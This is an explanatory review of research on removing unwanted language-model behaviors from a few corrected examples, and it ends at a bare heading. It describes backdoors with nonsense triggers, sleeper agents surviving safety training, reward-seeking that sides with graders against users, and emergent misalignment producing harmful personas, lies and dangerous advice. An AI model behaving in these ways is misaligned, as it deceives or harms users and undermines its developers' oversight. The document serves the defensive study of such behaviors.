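# How the regularity of an unwanted model behavior affects its removal from few examples

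## What counts as removing a behavior, and what makes a behavior regular?

Language models can learn unwanted behaviors from examples, such as flattering users, reciting private data, or giving hostile replies when a certain phrase appears. A developer usually discovers such a behavior from transcripts, and seldom has many that show it. With twenty transcripts, for example, the developer can write the reply the model should have given in each and train the model on the corrected versions. This training may remove the behavior altogether, or it may correct only those twenty conversations and some similar ones.

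One hypothesis is that misbehavior with a common structure, such as a general tendency to harm or flatter, is easy to remove because correcting one example helps correct the others. Arbitrary misbehavior, such as reacting to a secret code word or reciting memorized passwords, would have to be removed piece by piece. Testing this hypothesis requires agreement on what "removed" and "structure" mean, and neither definition is obvious.

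Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples, here the examples of correct behavior that make up the removal set. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that the correct reply becomes slightly more probable. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the adjustment also affects its replies to other prompts, sometimes in ways the developer wants and sometimes not. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes an input, and they change from prompt to prompt. Researchers compare them to find out whether two behaviors rely on the same internal computations. Some repair methods alter activations directly while the model runs, without changing the weights.

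"A handful" of examples here means anywhere from one to a few hundred. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single corrected example repaired models fine-tuned on 100 harmful ones, although the search for that example started from 10,000 candidates. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) mixed roughly two hundred corrected examples into some 20,000 ordinary texts.

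### How to tell whether a fix worked

The most common measure, the attack success rate, comes from research on backdoors, which are misbehaviors that a model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger (a word, a string, a date). The rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the behavior appears. Bouger and colleagues, for example, trained models to write "MY NAME IS BOB" after the words "Toska Meraki Tartle". To score this backdoor, they added the three words to each of 1,000 texts not used in training, let the model write 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) and searched the output for the exact phrase. For a behavior without a trigger, the developer instead counts misbehavior on ordinary prompts. In both cases the test prompts must be new, since a model can memorize twenty replies.

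An exact search is easy to run and its results are hard to dispute, but it can badly overstate removal. For example, a backdoor might make a model answer every triggered request with one fixed apology. If 100 triggered requests after a repair produce 5 exact apologies, 65 reworded apologies and 30 useful answers, the measured attack success rate is 5%, even though the trigger still kept the model from answering 70 of the requests.

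A stricter standard comes from Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. The repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and its responses to ordinary prompts should stay as they were. Write x for an ordinary prompt, τ(x) for the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and p and p′ for the model's distribution over responses before and after the repair. Then the two conditions are

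p′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p(· | x) and p′(· | x) ≈ p(· | x).

The 65 reworded apologies fail the first condition. The second condition is needed because a repair can do harm elsewhere. Kim and colleagues checked for such harm by measuring how often the target response appeared without the trigger, how well the model did on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, how often it gave harmful answers, and how far its token-by-token probabilities had drifted. One existing defense, CROW, cut the attack success rate on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters from 99.5% to 5%, averaged over six backdoors. The model also lost 14.8% of its capability, and its rate of harmful answers rose by almost 20 points.

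*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns demands of this sort into a task with fixed rules. The developer supplies one simple example per behavior, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis" for a fact the model gets wrong, or a sentence calling researchers coldhearted for a stereotype it should drop. The tests are harder than the examples, with a whole paragraph leading up to the capital of Mauritius. The model passes if it gives the right name a probability of at least 20%, or, for stereotypes, if it gives the stereotyped word less than 0.1%. Its average prediction error on general text also may not exceed 1 + ε times the original error, where ε is 0.00001 in the strictest version. A further set of texts, the hard negatives, tests whether the edit affects cases it shouldn't. For example, some paragraphs mention Mauritius but the correct completion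 is a different city, so a model that had merely learned to write "Port Louis" whenever Mauritius comes up would do badly on them.

With the strictest bound, ordinary fine-tuning raised the pass rate of a small model (170 million parameters) by only 0.3 percentage points on average across six kinds of behavior. A method that adjusted only about ten of the model's word-sense vectors per example raised it by 4.8 points. With a bound a hundred times looser, fine-tuning gained 5.7 points on average, but it gained 16.7 on making rare verbs agree with their subjects and just 1.1 on facts about newly prominent people and things. Agreement follows a rule and the facts are separate items, so we would expect this difference if structure helps. The evidence is weak, though, because the training paragraph about a new person may not contain the facts that are tested.

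General tests can miss overreach almost entirely. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected requests to which particular models had given harmful answers. Around each request they built a neighborhood of 19 variants with the same harmful aim and 10 harmless prompts that shared either its sentence structure or its alarming words. They then tested repairs that steer activations, but not fine-tuning. One repair changed a Gemma model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, by no more than about half a point, but reduced the share of harmless neighbors the model answered from 98.8% to 76.8%. Before any repair, the four models already refused between 18% and 40% of the prompts in the harmful neighborhoods, so a developer who does not measure this first will wrongly credit the repair with those refusals.

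A quick recovery can also have a mundane cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Differences in response length explained most of the almost immediate recovery that a few good examples seemed to produce.

### Suppression and erasure

Even if a fix passes all of these tests, the model may still be able to produce the behavior under another prompt or after further training. In that case the fix achieved suppression rather than erasure, the stronger result in which the model no longer has what it needs to produce the behavior.

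Nobody can look up a behavior in a model's weights and delete it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that a model differs from a database because there is no way to pick out the parameters that hold one training example. For removing training data, there is at least a clear standard. The repaired model should be statistically indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch without that data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that meet this standard. Refusing to answer questions about the removed data doesn't show that a model meets it. A model that refuses them all gets a perfect score on a test that penalizes correct answers, but a model that had never seen the data might make a sensible guess.

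The standard is much harder to apply to a harmful disposition, because no list of training documents corresponds to "being harmful" and someone has to decide what counts as harmful. Even for data, exact deletion doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing similar content. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a model that has trained on no copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still draw something that looks like him.

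Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that needs no retrained model for comparison. They count a fact as erased if the weights after unlearning would have been the same had the fact been different, or formally, if the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. They applied unlearning methods to a set of unrelated facts, then trained the model on four fifths of them and asked about the remaining fifth. Since the facts are unrelated, this training cannot teach the held-out ones, so any that come back must still have been in the weights. For facts from pretraining, the model's original general training, at least 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning came back.

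Work on other networks supports this. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers by adjusting activations to bring the forgotten class back, and found that most of the methods had only suppressed it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even fine-tuning on unrelated material can restore erased knowledge. This is probably because the erasure moved the weights only a short distance and the later training moved them back.

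Reliably suppressing a behavior without removing it may be good enough if the developer keeps the weights. Suppression is worth less if customers will fine-tune the model themselves, or if the behavior appears only after a cue, as in the 2024 sleeper agents experiment, where backdoors persisted through standard safety training.

### What makes a behavior regular

English verbs illustrate regularity. Anyone who knows *kiss–kissed* and *kick–kicked* can form the past tense of a verb they have never seen. *Go–went* shares no pattern with other verbs, so it has to be learned separately. Small families such as *sing–sang* and *ring–rang* fall in between. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) start from these examples in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* and measure a case's regularity as the probability that a model trained on n other cases gets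 it right. A regular case scores high even when n is small. In their experiments with image classifiers, the least regular pictures, many of them ambiguous or apparently mislabeled, stayed hard to classify even when the model had trained on 90% of the data.

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) uses a related quantity, the memorization score of a training example. This is the probability that a model gets the example right after training on all the data, minus the same probability after training on all the data except that example. The pair *go–went* would score high.

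An unwanted behavior is regular to the degree that one short rule, or one shared internal mechanism, accounts for all its instances. A network may use several unconnected mechanisms to produce a behavior that a person can describe in one sentence. Jiang and colleagues measured how well a model learns one case from others. Behaviors that are easy to learn from a few examples may also be easy to remove with a few, but this hypothesis doesn't follow from their measurements and needs separate evidence.

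It helps to assess regularity separately for a behavior's content (what the model does when it misbehaves) and its condition (the inputs on which it does so). This distinction helps organize the evidence, but networks may not separate the two. Kim and colleagues found that the direction in activation space that separates triggered from ordinary responses overlaps substantially with the directions that govern refusal of harmful requests, and that removing the trigger direction without care weakened the refusal directions.

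The table shows how the split applies to four cases. A persona is a pattern of behavior across many tasks that fits one character, and sycophancy is the habit of giving users the answer they would like.

| Behavior | Condition | Content | What training on one corrected example implies for the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful persona | Almost any prompt | Varied replies, all in keeping with one harmful character | Potentially a great deal, since a decent reply on one topic counts against the character behind all of them |
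| Sycophancy | The user reveals an opinion or hopes for praise | A reply that leans toward the user | Much, if praise, agreement and backing down share a mechanism; otherwise little beyond its own type |
| Backdoor in which a nonsense string produces a fixed phrase | The string is in the input | The same phrase every time | Nearly everything if the example contains the string; little or nothing if it does not |
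| Fifty memorized passwords | A request for one particular password | A different string each time | Nothing about the other 49 strings; at most a general habit of refusing such requests |

The expectations in the last column rest on an approximation given in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). When a model trains on example x, the change in its prediction for another input x′ depends on a term K(x′, x), which measures how similarly the two would change the weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this similarity as relatively stable throughout training. Questions about cooking and loans have little in common for a reader, but they may be similar in this sense if the same persona answers both.

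The backdoor is both regular and arbitrary. It is fully regular in the sense that one sentence describes it completely, but its condition is arbitrary because no one could infer the three nonsense words from the model's other behavior. The corrected examples that Bouger and colleagues used contained the trigger, followed by ordinary text. A developer who does not know the trigger can only write examples without it, where the model already behaves well and training has nothing to correct.

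In the password example, the arbitrary part is the content. Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, planted 200 passwords in a model, each after the words "My credential is", and recovered 37 by prompting with that phrase. A single edit to the weights, computed from an average over the passwords, reduced that number to zero. No rule links one password to the next, so the edit probably worked by damaging the shared mechanism that links the phrase to whatever follows it. The edit also damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. On a small sample of Wikipedia, the edited model predicted the next token correctly 10% of the time, against 40% for the original.

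## Why would a regular behavior need fewer examples to remove?

Twenty corrected transcripts cover a tiny part of what users may type, so a repair's success depends on how well each correction generalizes to other prompts. One explanation treats training as weighing evidence for competing descriptions of the model. Another calculates how a single weight update changes the model's responses to other prompts. The two explanations give the same predictions for personas and memorized secrets, but can give different ones for backdoors.

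### Training as a choice between hypotheses

Suppose a model's replies could come from a bad persona or a good one, and the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the bad one. These odds stand for the weight each persona has in producing the model's replies, rather than for the developer's opinion. If training works like Bayesian inference, each new example multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(example | bad persona) / P(example | good persona)

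Suppose the bad persona starts with a 90% share, or odds of 9:1, and each corrected reply is three times as likely under the good persona. The odds fall to 3:1 after one example, 1:1 after two and 1:27 after five, which leaves the bad persona with a share of under 4%. The five examples need to be evidence about the persona, but they don't need to resemble the prompts that users will send later, because the persona affects the replies to all those prompts.

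*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes internal structure that could play this role. It proposes that models simulate personas using high-level features that sit between the input and the lower-level features that select tokens.

The examples have to distinguish the personas from each other. Reducing the odds from 9 to 1 to 1 to 100 takes a factor of 900, which requires seven examples with a likelihood ratio of 3 but 72 with a ratio of 1.1. A polite answer about boiling eggs might have a ratio close to 1, since a hostile persona could easily give it too. Five paraphrases of one transcript also provide less evidence than five separate transcripts, because multiplying the ratios assumes the examples are independent given the persona.

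For a backdoor, the rival hypotheses are "always good" and "good unless triggered". Both predict the same reply to an untriggered prompt with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Ten thousand such examples multiply the odds by 1 ten thousand times and leave them at 9 to 1. Now add one clean reply to a triggered prompt. If "always good" gives that reply a probability near 1 and "good unless triggered" gives it 1%, the ratio is 100 and the odds move to 9 to 100, or about 8%. One example with the trigger achieves what no number of examples without it can. (For some specially built backdoors, cryptographers have proved a related limit on what tests without the trigger can reveal.)

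Reinforcement learning has the same limit. The model produces its own answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that the reward only evaluates behavior the model explores. If the trigger never comes up during training, the model never produces the bad reply and the reward cannot penalize it.

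Although "always good" is a simpler hypothesis than the trigger rule, its simplicity gives no further reason to expect training to drop the rule, because the odds of 9 to 1 already include any preference for simplicity. The poisoned training data gave the model enough evidence to outweigh that preference, and untriggered examples take none of that evidence away. Some theory does support such a preference. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that, in an idealized Bayesian version of reinforcement learning, the local learning coefficient, a rough measure of a policy's complexity, governs which policies the probability concentrates on. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies that earn poor rewards to complex ones that earn good rewards, and experiments in a small gridworld showed this pattern.

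### What one training step changes elsewhere

The other explanation needs no hypotheses. Let f(x, θ) be the log-probability that a model with weights θ gives the correct reply to prompt x. Write xᵤ for the prompt in the training example and xₒ for some other prompt. A training step with learning rate η changes the weights in the direction that raises f(xᵤ, θ) fastest:

Δθ = η ∇f(xᵤ)

The gradient ∇f(xᵤ) has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that weight increases. For a small step, the change on the other prompt is approximately its own gradient times the change in the weights:

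f(xₒ, θ + Δθ) − f(xₒ, θ) ≈ ∇f(xₒ) · Δθ = η ∇f(xₒ) · ∇f(xᵤ)

The inner product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on xᵤ also improves the reply to xₒ. If it is zero, the reply doesn't change, and if it is negative, the reply gets worse.

In a toy model, correcting one topic improves the others only if the topics share a weight. Let the model's score for good conduct on topic i be s + wᵢ, where s is shared by all topics and wᵢ is specific to topic i. The gradient of the cooking score has a 1 for s, a 1 for the cooking weight and zeros elsewhere. Its inner product with itself is 2, and its inner product with the gradient for loans is 1. Each training step on cooking therefore raises the loans score half as much as the cooking score. Without the shared weight, the second inner product would be 0, and the developer would have to correct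 every topic separately.

Real networks sometimes change broadly through something like s. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao et al., 2026) found that a single dominant component of the weight change accounted for over 99% of the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning. This result concerns an ability rather than a misbehavior, so it only shows that such a shared change is possible.

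The similarity term K from the previous section is part of a fuller formula. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one step into three factors. For a model that chooses one token from a vocabulary of V tokens, the change in its log-probabilities at step t is

Δ log πᵗ(y | xₒ) = −η Aᵗ(xₒ) Kᵗ(xₒ, xᵤ) Gᵗ(xᵤ, yᵤ) + O(η² ‖∇z(xᵤ)‖²)

Here z stands for the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into the probabilities π. The three factors do the following:

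- G = π(· | xᵤ) − yᵤ is the gap between the model's current prediction and the training target, where yᵤ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. It sets the direction and strength of the update.
- K = ∇z(xₒ) ∇z(xᵤ)ᵀ is a V × V table of inner products between the logit gradients for the two prompts. Researchers call it the empirical neural tangent kernel.
- A = I − 1πᵀ(xₒ) converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It depends only on the model's current prediction for xₒ.

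The remaining term shrinks with the square of the learning rate. For a reply of many tokens, Ren and Sutherland sum the contributions of all its tokens, and K then depends on the replies as well as the prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* avoids this complication by applying the formula only to the first token.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on a picture of a 4 raises the probability that the network assigns to the label "4" for other 4s and also for 9s, which look similar. It barely affects digits that look different. A large K can therefore spread a correction to cases where it is wrong, such as harmless requests worded like a harmful one.

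When a model with a backdoor already behaves well on untriggered prompts, G is almost zero for them. A training step on such a prompt therefore barely changes the model's behavior on any other prompt, however large K is. The result is the same in the Bayesian account, but the reason is a lack of evidence.

Whether the developer trains toward good replies or away from bad ones also matters. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Ren and Sutherland show that lowering a reply's probability moves most of the lost probability to whichever other reply was already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect.

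A model might give one insult with 60% probability, another insult with 30% and a decent answer with 10%. One large training step against the first insult (η = 1, applied directly to the logits) changes these to roughly 44%, 44% and 12%, so the second insult gains 14 percentage points and the decent answer only 2. A step of the same size toward the decent answer would have raised it from 10% to 31%. If a persona produces many similar bad replies, training against one may therefore mainly make another more likely. The effect is stronger when the rejected reply was already unlikely, so bad transcripts from a different model are especially risky for this kind of training.

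### Counting independent secrets

If the fifty memorized passwords from the earlier example are random, a developer who corrects five leaves the other forty-five in place. In Bayesian terms, each password is a separate question, and each example bears on only one of them. In gradient terms, the inner products between the parts of the network that store different passwords are close to zero.

Finding the passwords may take longer than correcting them. If each transcript contains one of the fifty at random, the developer will need about 225 transcripts on average to see every password. Early transcripts mostly reveal new passwords, but when only one is missing, each transcript has a 1 in 50 chance of containing it.

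The number of examples needed depends on how many independent pieces the behavior has, which may be far fewer than its instances. If the fifty passwords came from five templates, such as a city followed by a year, and the model stored the templates, one correction per template might be enough. A persona is close to being a single piece. Most real behaviors probably lie between these cases, as the small families of irregular verbs do.

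Learning shows a similar contrast. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) report that models learn factual knowledge steadily but slowly, and that it takes up significant capacity. This fits the idea that separate facts need separate storage, but does not show that they need separate removal.

The counting argument assumes that the developer wants to remove each secret individually. Five examples might well teach the model a general rule, such as refusing every request for a password. That rule would suppress the other forty-five passwords without erasing them, and would also make the model refuse harmless requests that look similar.

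### Where these accounts can fail

The result of the odds calculation depends on which hypotheses it includes. With only a good persona and a bad one, five examples reduce the chance of bad conduct to under 4%. Suppose we add a third, narrow hypothesis, "good on topics like those in the removal set, bad elsewhere", with a tenth of the good persona's starting weight. It predicts the five corrected replies as well as the good persona does, so the weights of the bad, good and narrow hypotheses go from 9 : 1 : 0.1 to 9 : 243 : 24.3. The chance of bad conduct on other topics is then about 12%. More examples on the same topics can never bring it below 9%, because they don't distinguish the narrow hypothesis from the good persona. A developer would do better to spread the same number of examples over very different topics.

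Unlike Bayesian inference, gradient training can overwrite a behavior without any evidence against it. Consider another toy model, in which the score for good conduct is s on an ordinary prompt and s − b on a triggered one, and a standard logistic curve turns scores into probabilities. If s = 2 and b = 5, the model behaves well on 88% of ordinary prompts and 5% of triggered ones. Training on ordinary prompts alone might raise s to 6, since there are still errors to correct. The model then behaves well on nearly all ordinary prompts and on 73% of triggered ones, even though no example contained the trigger. But b is still 5, so the backdoor has been suppressed rather than erased, and it would return if later training lowered s again.

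The Bayesian and gradient accounts therefore make different predictions about untriggered examples. If the hypotheses "always good" and "good unless triggered" agree on every ordinary prompt, Bayesian inference leaves their odds unchanged. Gradient training can still weaken the backdoor if the examples differ from what the model would have written and if ordinary and triggered prompts share weights. The effect depends on the size of that difference and how much the weights overlap, and the Bayesian calculation includes neither.

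Experiments suggest that networks do share more between unrelated inputs than their content would lead us to expect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The activations differed even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding that difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. A narrow behavior can therefore leave a mark on inputs that have nothing to do with it. It would be reasonable to infer that training on such inputs could disturb the behavior, but the experiment did not test removal. (Overlap between the activation changes of different backdoors is a related measure.)

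*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more direct example of training that changes a trait without visible evidence. A judge with a hidden trait scored a model's outputs, and the trait passed to the model through the scores. In one condition, the trait concerned sloths and lemurs, but the outputs were numbers in which a reader would have found nothing about animals. The model shifted in the judge's direction by 0.089 on the measure of transfer. When the reward was averaged over tokens, the model's policy moved only about a sixth as far, but the model still shifted by 0.033, with six of eight pairs of runs shifting in the judge's direction.

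People are also poor judges of which behaviors share a mechanism. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a project that trained models to show more or less of each of 24 propensities and measured the effect on the others. Sixteen sets of predictions were scored on a scale based on rank correlation, where a perfect forecast would have scored about 0.85 and an uninformed one near 0. With blank predictions counted as no effect, the entries scored between 0.19 and 0.30, and the best drew on human psychology. These scores are clearly better than chance, so people can recognize some structure in the spillover, but they are too low for a developer to conclude that two behaviors will disappear together because they seem alike.

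The gradient formula describes only one small step, while a repair may take hundreds. Ren and Sutherland extend it to longer training by assuming that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable, and they support this assumption with experiments on digits and language models. The assumption is least safe when a repair changes the model a lot.

### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

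In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so the examples change as the model does. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward and acts on that.

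A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. If a fixed amount of training is split evenly across n environments, a habit that is useful in only one of them gets 1/n of the training. If practice with a general strategy in one environment also carries over to every other environment at a rate c, the strategy gets the equivalent of 1/n + c(n − 1)/n in each environment. With a single environment, the two amounts are equal. With 100 environments and c = 0.05, the habit gets 0.01 and the general strategy gets about 0.06, or six times as much.

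*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of reward-seeking, works with similar quantities. It builds on the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, whose simplest form is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

where p is the share of attempts that show the trait, r₁ is the average reward with it and r₀ the average reward without it. The model adds skills that improve with practice and transfer between environments. In its simulations, reward-seeking can take over from a very low starting share if the training is varied enough, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The post itself calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, getting better at a task without thinking about reward does nothing for the reward-seeking version of the same skill. A commenter also objected that arithmetic generalizes well across environments too,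 so a taste for general strategies need not produce reward-seeking.

The starting share matters because of the factor p(1 − p). Given the same difference in reward, a trait that appears in half of all attempts changes about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1% of them. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, explores these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and argues that a model's traits deserve attention before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

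Evidence from actual training runs is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of one OpenAI model sided more with their grader, against users or developers. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find it. Varied training may favor reward-seeking without always producing it.

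None of this work directly shows how to remove a trait from a few examples, but the same arithmetic suggests an answer. If a penalty in one environment carries over to the others at a rate of 0.05, then penalizing a trait in 20 environments should reduce it in an untouched one about as much as a direct penalty there. A habit that does not transfer between environments would not change in the untouched one. This inference assumes that decreases in a trait carry over between environments the same way increases do, which may be false. The trait must also appear during training to be penalized. If it shows up in one attempt in a thousand, a run of 200 attempts has about an 18% chance of producing at least one instance. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* lists, among the central open questions of its research, whether training against misaligned preferences will fail.

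## How many examples remove general harmfulness or a harmful persona, and what remains?

Researchers have used hundreds of examples to teach models that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and more recently a single example to restore refusals that a model had lost. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful ones with safe replies, mostly refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Without any, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand.

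The model with 2,000 safety examples generalized too far, reacting with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" But examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected less against harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than examples phrased as instructions did. Both phrasings ask for the same thing, so the models had learned something narrower than a rule against helping with burglary.

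### Restoring refusals that a model has lost

More recent work studies models that initially refuse harmful requests but stop doing so after fine-tuning. *Safety at One Shot* repaired such models with a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. The researchers trained each model on this example ten times. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

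| Model | Originally | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair returned Mistral and Qwen to roughly their original level of safety, which was not very high. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a database task had weakened its refusals, and ten repair examples reduced its harmfulness rate from 12.4% to 0%. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples.

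How much harmful behavior a single example removes depends on the example. On an older Llama model that answered 95.2% of harmful requests, each of three general refusals, used alone, reduced that rate to 0.3% or less. A refusal to help with malware reduced it to 16.4%, and a refusal to give tailored financial advice reduced it to 15.2%. Even the worst example removed most of the behavior, but a developer with one transcript can't assume that it is one of the best. With more examples, the models' performance on their other tasks began to drop noticeably while safety hardly improved.

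The gradients help explain why one example can have such a large effect. The researchers split the weight change that a refusal produces into separate directions and ranked them by strength. The top 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the total, depending on the model. For the three general refusals, the main directions also overlapped heavily with those of the average over the whole safety set, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94 out of 1. This overlap is the more important result because it means that different refusals change the weights in similar ways, so the inner products between their gradients should be large and a correction to one should carry over to the others.

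Training on the single refusal also worked against a backdoor that made the Llama model answer harmful requests containing a trigger. The model's rate of answering these requests fell from 92.7% to 0%, although the refusal did not contain the trigger. Before the repair, the model also answered 12.4% of harmful requests without the trigger, so training could still correct some harmful behavior on ordinary requests. A backdoor that does not change the model's behavior on requests without the trigger would be a harder test.

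Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without any harmful training data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 ordinary instructions, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Two versions with extra safety training started at 0% and rose to 59.6% and 85.7%. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions, fifty safety examples were enough.

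Guo and colleagues conclude that the ordinary fine-tuning had overridden refusal without erasing it. They translated the activations at each layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Words that begin a refusal still gained strength through the later layers, but words that begin a compliant answer gained more. This is fairly good evidence that the model still had what it needed to refuse.

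Two of their other results are less convincing than they look. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but those activations almost completely determine the next word. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut the rate of harmful replies from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other, but a refusal naturally follows an apology even in a model with little safety training.

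Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds of examples to teach refusal, while Guo and colleagues needed ten to restore it. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but ten examples seem very few for teaching a model to recognize harmful requests from scratch. This also suggests that the model Guo and colleagues used could already recognize them.

Safety examples can restore a model's refusal rate without restoring its other abilities. Fine-tuning on 5,000 instructions had also reduced the Llama models' MMLU scores from 63–69% to 28–31%, where guessing gives about 25%. The safety examples raised the score of one safety-trained version by only about 2 points and the other by about half a point.

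### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Refusal is an unusually uniform behavior, since the model only has to recognize a harmful request and decline it. But a harmful persona affects many kinds of replies, including replies to harmless questions. Researchers can produce such a persona through emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

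*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found that training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, mathematics or car maintenance has the same effect. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared in reasoning models after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Some of these models referred to themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

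Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts on which it is most active. From a dictionary of 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data. They added each one to GPT-4o's activations and kept the ten that affected misalignment most strongly.

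The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model reply like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

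Another experiment explains how bad car advice could strengthen such a character. Fine-tuning lowers a model's loss by making the training replies more probable. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o lowered the loss on every bad-advice dataset and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. In the odds calculation, the likelihood ratio therefore favors the toxic persona for bad advice on any of these subjects, and usually favors the ordinary assistant for correct advice. So we expect training on correct advice about one subject to improve the model's conduct on others.

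Other features change along with the toxic persona. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the features whose activity had fallen most and found one that is active at the start of the assistant's replies and on explanatory text typical of ChatGPT. Adding this "assistant persona" feature back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Removing it from the original model had only a limited harmful effect, so the feature seems to protect against misalignment, though losing it does not seem to be enough to cause misalignment.

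Open models show a similar pattern. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning amplifies features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and suppresses those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Only 7% to 27% of features changed, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change.

A harmful persona is therefore more regular than its varied replies suggest, but it may still have several parts. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight open models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with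 almost the same overall misalignment rate often differed widely in individual behaviors, so a fix that brings the overall rate to zero may not reduce all eight equally.

### Re-aligning GPT-4o

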